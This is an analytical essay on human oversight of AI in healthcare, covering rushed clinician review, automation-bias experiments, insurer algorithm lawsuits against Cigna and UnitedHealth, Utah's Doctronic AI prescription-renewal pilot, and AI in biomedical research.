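Hospitals often respond to poor checking with more training. A cardiology professor in the Netherlands told van Voorst that "trainings are being attended en masse to check off the checkbox" while doctors' minds are already on the next patient. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a later commentary based on workshops and hospital fieldwork, argues that continual training in digital skills adds to the strain on staff and gives a false sense of security, because clinicians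 still don't become software specialists. Half an hour of training on how one tool fails is still worthwhile if the hospital takes something else off the schedule.

Staff who fall behind may also use tools that the hospital has not approved. The pharmacist could paste a patient's record and the drafted list into a public chatbot and ask whether they match. This takes twenty seconds and might catch some errors. But the patient's data has left the hospital, the chatbot may make the same mistake as the drafting system, and the hospital still believes that a pharmacist did the check. The Doximity survey of physicians' daily AI use doesn't measure unapproved use, since few of the physicians had clear rules to break. It does suggest that a hospital can't rely on its list of approved tools to know what staff use. Banning chatbots would not reduce the workload that made them attractive, so a hospital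 should also ask staff, anonymously, which tools they use and what they are trying to get done.

Sometimes no one is available to review an AI's output. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that clinicians are often unavailable to supervise AI, ineffective at it, or both. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he finds that clinicians are most rushed in poorly funded settings, where small hospitals also lack the staff to test AI themselves and so rely on their clinicians even more. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, he gives the example of a tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist must double-check its answers, places without one cannot use it.

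### Experiments that vary the time

The experiments partly support the common expectation that hurried reviewers rely on AI more, but they are less clear than the accounts from hospitals.

The experiment closest to clinical work is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 trained pathologists estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this once alone and again, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

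The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, found that in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29, the AI led a pathologist to correct a mistake. On average, estimates were still closer to the truth with AI than without it.

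Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The average error was about 19 percentage points without time pressure and 28 with it, though this comparison rests on only 38 cases and is suggestive at best. Pathologists also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

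Time pressure can also reduce the benefit of looking things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions alone and then with a tool for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under little time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure. The search tool was not AI, but checking an AI's answer against a patient's record or a cited paper is similar work. Hospitals that give reviewers links to sources should expect little benefit if reviewers don't have time to open them.

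Results from outside medicine are mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that it does. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the AI's answer after giving their own relied on wrong advice only marginally more when hurried. The paper also describes earlier work in which people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. That makes sense if they had already answered, because keeping their own answer was quickest. By the same reasoning, a hurried pharmacist who starts from an AI draft would leave the draft unchanged. Time pressure may therefore push people toward whichever answer is already on the screen, although none of these experiments tested that explanation in a hospital.

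### What the logs can show

Most software that drafts documents for approval can record when a reviewer opened each one, whether she looked at the patient's record, what she changed and when she approved it. In the pharmacist's case, the records and a later audit would show the following:

| | 120 lists a day | 150 lists a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per list | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Median time per list | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
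| Lists approved within 30 seconds | None | 24% |
| Lists the pharmacist corrects | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong lists that reach patients each day | About 1 | About 2 |

The median review time (the time for the middle list when the lists are sorted from fastest to slowest) doesn't change, because she still checks most lists properly. The correction rate falls so little that a manager would probably put it down to chance. The share of very quick approvals shows the problem much more clearly. A hospital can set the cut-off for these by timing how long it takes to read a draft. For example, if a typical list takes 40 seconds to read, a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read it.

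The hospital should break these figures down by hour and by queue length. If quick approvals rise from 3% at 9 a.m. to 40% just before noon, and the patients are similar, the deadline is a better explanation than the pharmacist's character.

Override rates are harder to interpret. The share of outputs that a reviewer corrects is roughly the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors she catches. If the log shows a 2% override rate, it could be that 2.5% of outputs are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, or that 10% are wrong and she catches 20%.

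To tell the two cases apart, someone with enough time has to recheck lists she has approved. In a random sample of 300, an auditor who spots every error should find one or two errors in the first case and about 24 in the second. The hospital can also measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Until it has done one of these, a 98% acceptance rate among its clinicians is no evidence that the system is good, though vendors may well present it that way.

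Timing data can also mislead. A long review time may only mean that the pharmacist answered the phone with the window open, and she may need just fifteen seconds for a patient she discussed on the ward an hour ago. Managers should therefore treat a quick approval as a reason to look at the case, not as grounds for punishment, because staff who are punished for quick approvals will learn to leave windows open.

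### Insurers accused of reviewing in name only

The most extreme reports of rushed review come from US health insurance. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for a given diagnosis and flags mismatches. Former employees said the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

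According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed about 75 full-time doctors to review them. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about five years at that pace. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled.

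PxDx is more than a decade old and works from a fixed list, so it is hardly AI by current standards, but it is relevant here because of how doctors review its output. The same doctors would give a much more capable system no more scrutiny if it sent them the same batches.

Patients' appeals did little to expose mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, lost his first appeal after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. He won only when an outside reviewer examined his record, seven months after the test. So an insurer or hospital can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that its reviewers are doing their job.

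Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it never denies care because the reviews happen after treatment. The last point is fair, since the patients had already had their tests and the harm was a bill. But faster payment seems unlikely to have been the only purpose. In 2014 Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without review, and it estimated in a company presentation that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

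Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. At the end of March 2025, the California judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs rewrite them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

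Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, in which a court decides whether a few people may sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. In the Connecticut case, Cigna has argued that the suit relies on a "misleading" news article and misunderstands its process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

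UnitedHealth has been accused of setting staff targets for agreeing with an algorithm. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for older people who enter a nursing facility after a hospital stay, and uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long each will need to stay there. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises a November 2023 report by the news site STAT that the company had pressed medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. STAT's account of its reporting, published by the Online Journalism Awards, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who risked dismissal if they strayed from it.

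The target applied to patients overall, so a longer stay for one could be offset by a shorter stay for another. But if the average projected stay were 20 days, 1% would be less than five hours per patient. Staff using independent judgement could hardly have met such a target unless the algorithm was already almost perfect on average.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. In a court brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it added that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they judge each case individually by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. According to the brief, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use the software to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary, but they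 make the final decision on the review date. The brief puts the staff at about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians.

Even if all of this is accurate, the software could affect who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict projects a stay of 17 days, the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, and the patient is still slow on the stairs. The coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a physician. If her employer judges her by how closely stays match the projections, she has a reason to refer it. The physician may then review the file carefully and never see the projection, but the target has still influenced which patients reach the physician and when. To find out whether this happened, a court would need to know how the company evaluated its coordinators.

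In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make these recommendations, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. The *Order* also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the rise alone can't show which of them caused it, or whether the extra denials were wrong.

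Most of the original claims in the case have failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question, under contract law, is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-September to submit expert evidence for class certification. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

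A similar case against Humana is also at an early stage. In August 2025 a federal judge let members of its Medicare plans pursue claims of fraud and breach of contract over its alleged use of AI in coverage decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The case had not yet reached class certification when the court issued an *Order* on the timetable in July 2026. The central accusations in all three cases remain unproven.

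### Giving reviewers the time

Atiku and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how much checking remains once AI does the drafting, and reserve time for it before they count the AI as extra capacity. For the medication lists, the hospital would time some proper checks, find that each takes about three minutes, and state in the scope of use that one pharmacist can approve at most 120 lists in six hours.

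Delay and understaffing also hurt patients. If 150 people are due to go home and the pharmacist stops at 120, the other thirty wait, perhaps overnight, in beds that emergency patients need. The cap in this example prevents about one wrong list a day but delays thirty discharges. Unless the errors are very serious, a cap without extra staff could easily do more harm than the skimming did.

But the hospital could instead pay for more pharmacist time. Before it had AI, 150 lists would have taken a pharmacist 15 hours. With AI and proper checks they take seven and a half, which is an hour and a half more than the pharmacist has. A hospital that refuses to pay for the extra time is insisting on saving nine hours when it can safely save only seven and a half. Seen this way, the dispute is about how much of the time AI saves should go back into checking. A hospital that can't find a pharmacist to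 hire has to consider which checks it can drop.

Extra time won't entirely prevent clinicians from deferring to algorithms. Pakenham-Walsh quotes a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues that attributes this deference as much to cognitive pressures as to structural ones. People followed a failing heart-sound tool even when they were sitting in a quiet room.

A hospital could let a reviewer pause the queue or ask for help when she thinks it has become unsafe, without any effect on her pay or ranking. This right costs less than hiring more staff, but it is of little use if her thirty remaining lists go to an equally busy colleague, so the hospital has to name someone to take the overflow or decide which patients can wait. It should also exclude time spent on overrides from any speed target and drop targets for agreement with the AI. Managers can still use agreement rates to find problems,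 as long as nobody's job depends on them.

### Dropping checks that do nothing

For the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited roles, since a reviewer can do a narrower job better. He points out that explaining a result kindly to a patient and double-checking its accuracy are different jobs, and that a hospital has to say which one it wants clinicians to do.

Suppose that 50 of the 150 patients go home on the same drugs they were taking when they arrived. Ordinary software can confirm that those lists match, and the pharmacist could check a random five of them. Checking five takes 15 minutes and leaves her almost three and a half minutes for each of the other 100 lists, which is more than she had when she was checking 120. The random sample is meant to show how often a patient's drugs should have been changed but weren't. If it turns up several such cases in a month,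 the hospital can put the unchanged lists back in her queue.

In the long run, Price wants developers and regulators to test medical AI on the assumption that it must work with little or no clinician oversight, with experts auditing random samples afterwards. This makes sense even when a hospital plans to keep a reviewer, because on the busiest days the reviewer may contribute almost nothing. If a system is safe for a task only with careful review, and that review won't happen, the hospital shouldn't use it for that task.

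Removing a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each case takes very little protection away from patients, and makes it harder to blame a clinician for an error she had no real chance of catching. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain that having a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, as happens when a clinician signs off without reviewing the case.

For insurance claims, it would be better to let software approve claims alone and send every proposed refusal on medical grounds to a doctor with enough time to open the file. Removing the doctor altogether would leave patients with the same refusals and not even a nominal check. Cigna would have little reason to object to automatic approvals, since it describes PxDx as a way to approve claims quickly. Having doctors review the refusals would probably be expensive. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive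 whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. But before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than the bill, and an insurer that doesn't want to fund a real review can still pay the claim instead.

The case for dropping the reviewer is strongest where the alternative is no care. If a rural clinic has no eye specialist and the nearest one has a nine-month waiting list, the clinic should compare the AI working alone with nine months of untreated disease, because prompt specialist review isn't available. It might let the AI clear patients without review and save the specialist's few hours for patients the AI flags and a small random sample of those it clears. Some patients would go home with a disease the AI had missed. The clinic would have to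 tell patients that nobody had checked their result, and keep appointments available for those whose sight gets worse.

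## A worked case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system can take over a small medical decision from doctors. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot and a network of telehealth doctors, could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time and collects data on the results. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

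The main aim is to prevent lapses in treatment, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient who has run out of refills for her blood pressure tablets needs a clinician to authorise more, and may go without them while the pharmacist tries to reach one. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state.

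### What Doctronic may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, for twelve months. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to its terms, which amount to a scope of use:

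| Item | Terms | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, with no new drugs or changes of dose | The old dose may no longer be right |
| Drugs | A fixed list of 192, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners | The same rules cover very different risks |
| Exclusions | Controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them | No excluded patient groups, such as pregnant women |
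| Required inputs | Proof of identity, a photo of the label or bottle, and a check of Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records | No test results or doctors' notes |
| Escalation | A Utah-licensed Doctronic physician takes over if information conflicts, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing harm | No response time and no numerical threshold |
| Expiry | Twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more | No rule about new versions of the AI |

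Once the AI has matched the patient to the prescription, it asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription, and the pharmacist sees that the order came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for one at any point.

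This scope of use is likely better than most hospitals have. Anyone can read it, and a pharmacist could use it to check whether the AI may renew a particular drug. Its main weakness is that the AI relies mostly on what patients report about their own health.

### Three phases

The agreement gives the AI more independence in stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
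2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The AI therefore starts at autonomy level A2 and moves to A3 in the second phase. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company has described a lighter version of review, in which it will check 10% of cases in the second phase and random samples in the third. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, the second phase would then involve about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The state's published list of changes to the contract includes no such reduction, so the signed terms presumably still apply.

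The state has changed the rule for when the second phase begins. Originally the AI could advance after 250 renewals of any kind. If 3% of those had been for blood thinners, physicians would have checked only seven or eight blood thinner renewals before the AI began sending them alone. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before all of them have advanced. This is an improvement, although 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%.

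The signed agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Utah's second renewal pilot, with the psychiatric company Legion Health, sets one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000.

### The first five months

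Doctronic had little evidence about renewals when it started. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating a new sore throat is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on an antidepressant.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, when physicians were still approving every renewal. It gave only percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

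| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found it appropriate (3%) | 22 |
| Escalate (28%) | Physician agreed (69%) | 193 |
| | Physician thought the AI overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the results "very reasonable". That is fair for a first trial in which physicians caught the doubtful cases. But the 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it, and the second physician weighed in only after the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. Even at 97%, Doctronic would fail the test the state set for Legion.

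The state also told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because they don't show how often a second physician would have questioned a renewal that the first had approved. But they suggest that the objections reflected more than personal taste. If each physician had asked for more information in a random 9% of cases, the second would have backed about 9% of the first's objections. The second backed about a third of them, though knowing that a colleague had objected may have influenced those decisions.

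The figures leave out most of what matters for the decision to let the AI act alone:

- Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They objected often enough to show that they weren't approving everything, but their employer needs high agreement to advance. The state has started an independent review.
- The physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stay in hospital, the AI and both physicians could all be wrong together. Minutes from the State of Utah record the medical board's chair, Alan Smith, raising this problem.
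- The sample was small. If it covered 250 requests, the 3% that neither physician found appropriate would be about five cases.
- Nobody reported what happened to the patients, or how often ordinary renewals by doctors would pass the same review.

After about three months, the office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may never think to report it to an AI office.

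The physicians who objected mostly did so because they lacked information. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* gives confirmatory lab results as an example. If the AI had been acting alone, the renewals these physicians objected to would have gone to the pharmacy.

The excessive escalations made patients wait for a physician they may not have needed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the AI gets better at telling the cases apart, approving more of the 87 will also mean approving some of the 193 that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. This trade-off is a value judgement that the state should make, and the state has said it is in no hurry. After any such change, physicians would need to review a new set of cases, because the published figures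 describe the more cautious system.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board says it learned of the pilot only once the system was live. The signers argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and decide whether the dose is still right. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

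The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting.

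Refusing to suspend the pilot was reasonable, because stopping it would have removed few risks while physicians were approving every renewal. The board's objection is stronger against the second phase. The objection also compares the AI with a careful renewal that many patients don't get. The office later noted that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one.

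The state's answer on consultation is weaker. Officials chose the medical professionals who reviewed the plan, and the board, the public body with the most relevant knowledge, had no chance to object before patients used the system. Doctronic's own proposal had promised to share its results with the board. The state did have legal authority to run the pilot, and the board, made up mostly of doctors, has an interest in keeping prescribing for doctors.

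Other critics agreed with the board that renewal is a clinical task. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote that treating it as low-risk administrative work is unsafe. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and officials asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The board can now comment before launch, but the office and the licensing division still decide. Patients have less influence. They can read the agreement, give feedback and file complaints, which meets part of what public authorization requires. The partial list of advisers that the state showed the board names clinicians, researchers, a legislator and an investor, but nobody serving as a patient.

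The pilot's status under federal law is unsettled. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal requirements, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The FDA's restraint lets the pilot continue, but it doesn't mean the agency has examined the system and found it safe.

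### The May memorandum

On 6 May 2026 the office responded to several of the criticisms in a *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Most of it concerns medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets in March, but it doesn't reliably show that her kidneys have been getting worse since then. The office considered three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | Main drawback |
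|---|---|---|
| A | Obtain the patient's record from another provider, or hold a free telehealth visit, before the AI can renew | Shuts out patients who have no accessible record and don't want a visit |
| B | Recommend one or the other on the first or second use, and record the reason if the patient declines | Patients who decline can still get a renewal without either |
| C | Carry on as before | Leaves the gap in information as it is |

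The office recommended B. It estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, the people the pilot is most likely to help. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without a prescriber's approval. But the office conceded that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the customer and talks to her face to face, and because records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

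Another argument for B relies on a false claim. The office wrote that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office also requires current laboratory values for several other drugs on the list.

Those demands are the best part of the memorandum, because they fit the checks to the drug:

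- **Flecainide**, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with any others of its kind.
- **Blood thinners.** Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" goes to a physician. The first renewal should last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about 90 days, a review twice a year and current laboratory values on file.
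- **Steroids.** The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Long-term prednisone needs a physician visit at 60 days and every three months afterwards.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, needs a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

Together with option B, these rules would be a sensible compromise. Patients on riskier drugs would have to get tests and see a physician, while patients on allergy tablets would need neither. But the list of riskier drugs looks incomplete because it omits ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding and which Doctronic lists in the same class as the three blood thinners the office named.

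The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can be habit-forming, and the original agreement promised to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse. Both drugs had been listed even though several Utah clinicians reviewed the list before launch, which supports the board's claim that it could have contributed something.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

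The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a renewal caused a brain bleed in a patient who renewed five drugs every month at $4 each, she would have paid $120 in six months, so her damages would be limited to $200.

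The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the limit lifted for claims about renewals. It was right to insist, because a company that takes over a clinical decision and disclaims responsibility for it has little to lose from a bad one. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves. But how far a company like Doctronic is liable remains uncertain. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts haven't worked this out, mostly because they haven't been asked to.

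A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, but that shouldn't count as supervision. The office says the name puts an accountable practitioner behind each order. In the signed agreement, however, the licensing division promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. This may be fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it weakens the accountability the office describes. An injured patient may still be able to sue the physician.

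### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals to initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to assess adults' acne from photographs and answers to set questions, and to prescribe creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe alone and a physician will review its decisions daily. After that, physicians will check a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

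The state has written tighter rules this time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must send away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It can't prescribe tablets. To advance, it must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and never miss an exclusion, although 100 patients may include too few excluded people to test properly whether it catches them. A severe injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every case.

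According to the state's page, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, but ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one. The two sources also give different schedules for the later reviews, so whoever audits the pilot will have to start from the signed agreement, as with Doctronic.

The state treats a first prescription as a bigger step than a renewal, although a mistaken renewal can do more harm. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while the wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation that stops when the patient stops using it. The acne pilot is riskier in one respect, because no doctor has made a diagnosis and the AI could mistake another skin disease for acne and delay its treatment.

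Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. Utah approved Nolla's pilot without a public answer to either question. At the same time, it approved pilots for August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that all three pilots could eventually run without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots. This addresses one of the main complaints about how Utah began with Doctronic.

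Doctronic's own twelve-month agreement was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state extended it, which the office had said would take a new decision. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, the company must give the state a written report covering any harm to patients, complaints and lawsuits. Because Doctronic will write that report itself, the independent review matters more for deciding whether its AI should renew prescriptions alone.

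## Deciding about AI in biomedical research and drug development

A mistaken prescription renewal can harm one identifiable patient within weeks, whereas an error in research can spread through later studies before it affects anyone. Suppose a team asks an AI agent to clean a set of health records, and it records everyone with a blank smoking field as a non-smoker. The team then publishes a paper in which a vitamin seems to protect the lungs. Two other groups cite the paper, and a review pools it with similar results. Four years later, a company starts a trial partly because of that review, and the trial fails without anyone knowing why.

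These researchers had four years to find their mistake, far longer than the minutes a radiologist has to overrule a wrong flag. Most research therefore has less need for a person to approve each output immediately, and more need for records that let someone trace a result back to the raw data. Clinical trials are the exception because participants can be harmed right away.

### Who decides at each stage

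| Stage | Who decides | What an AI error could do | When it tends to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of hypothesis | The lead researcher and the funder, or a company's project team | Draw a lab to a question because it is easy to answer | Perhaps never |
| Data analysis | The lead researcher and a statistician | Produce a false association | When someone tries to repeat the result |
| Trial recruitment | The sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial), an ethics committee and the doctors who enrol patients | Leave out people who should have been eligible | When doctors give the drug to patients like them |
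| Safety reports | The sponsor's safety staff and the regulator | File a serious reaction as a minor one | After more patients have had the reaction |
| Writing and peer review | Authors, reviewers and editors | Cite studies that don't exist or don't support the claim | When a reader looks them up |
| Submission to a regulator | The sponsor submits and the regulator decides | Support a wrong conclusion about dose, safety or quality | After approval, in far more patients |

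Outsiders have the least say at the hypothesis stage. The FDA leaves drug discovery out of its guidance on AI, which is reasonable for safety because a badly chosen molecule still has to pass laboratory tests and trials. But the choice of hypothesis also affects which diseases get attention, and scientists now share that choice with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. These scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and scientists who join such a plan are probably keener on AI than most.

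If many labs put the same request to similar models, they may end up working on similar things. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, they concluded that AI increases individual scientists' impact while narrowing the range of science as a whole. Some of that narrowing might reflect where good datasets already exist. Either way, a lead researcher who makes a sensible choice for her own lab can't see the narrowing, so funders would have to look for it.

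In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) suggest that a researcher review the people an AI selects for a trial. This will catch patients who shouldn't take part, but not those the AI wrongly left out. If the AI goes through 2,000 records and proposes 100 patients, the researcher never sees the other 1,900. If 57 of those were eligible and most were over 75, doctors would learn little from the trial about that age group. If the researcher also checked a random 100 of the rejected records, they would find about three eligible patients, which is enough to prompt a further look.

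### Context of use and the FDA's seven steps

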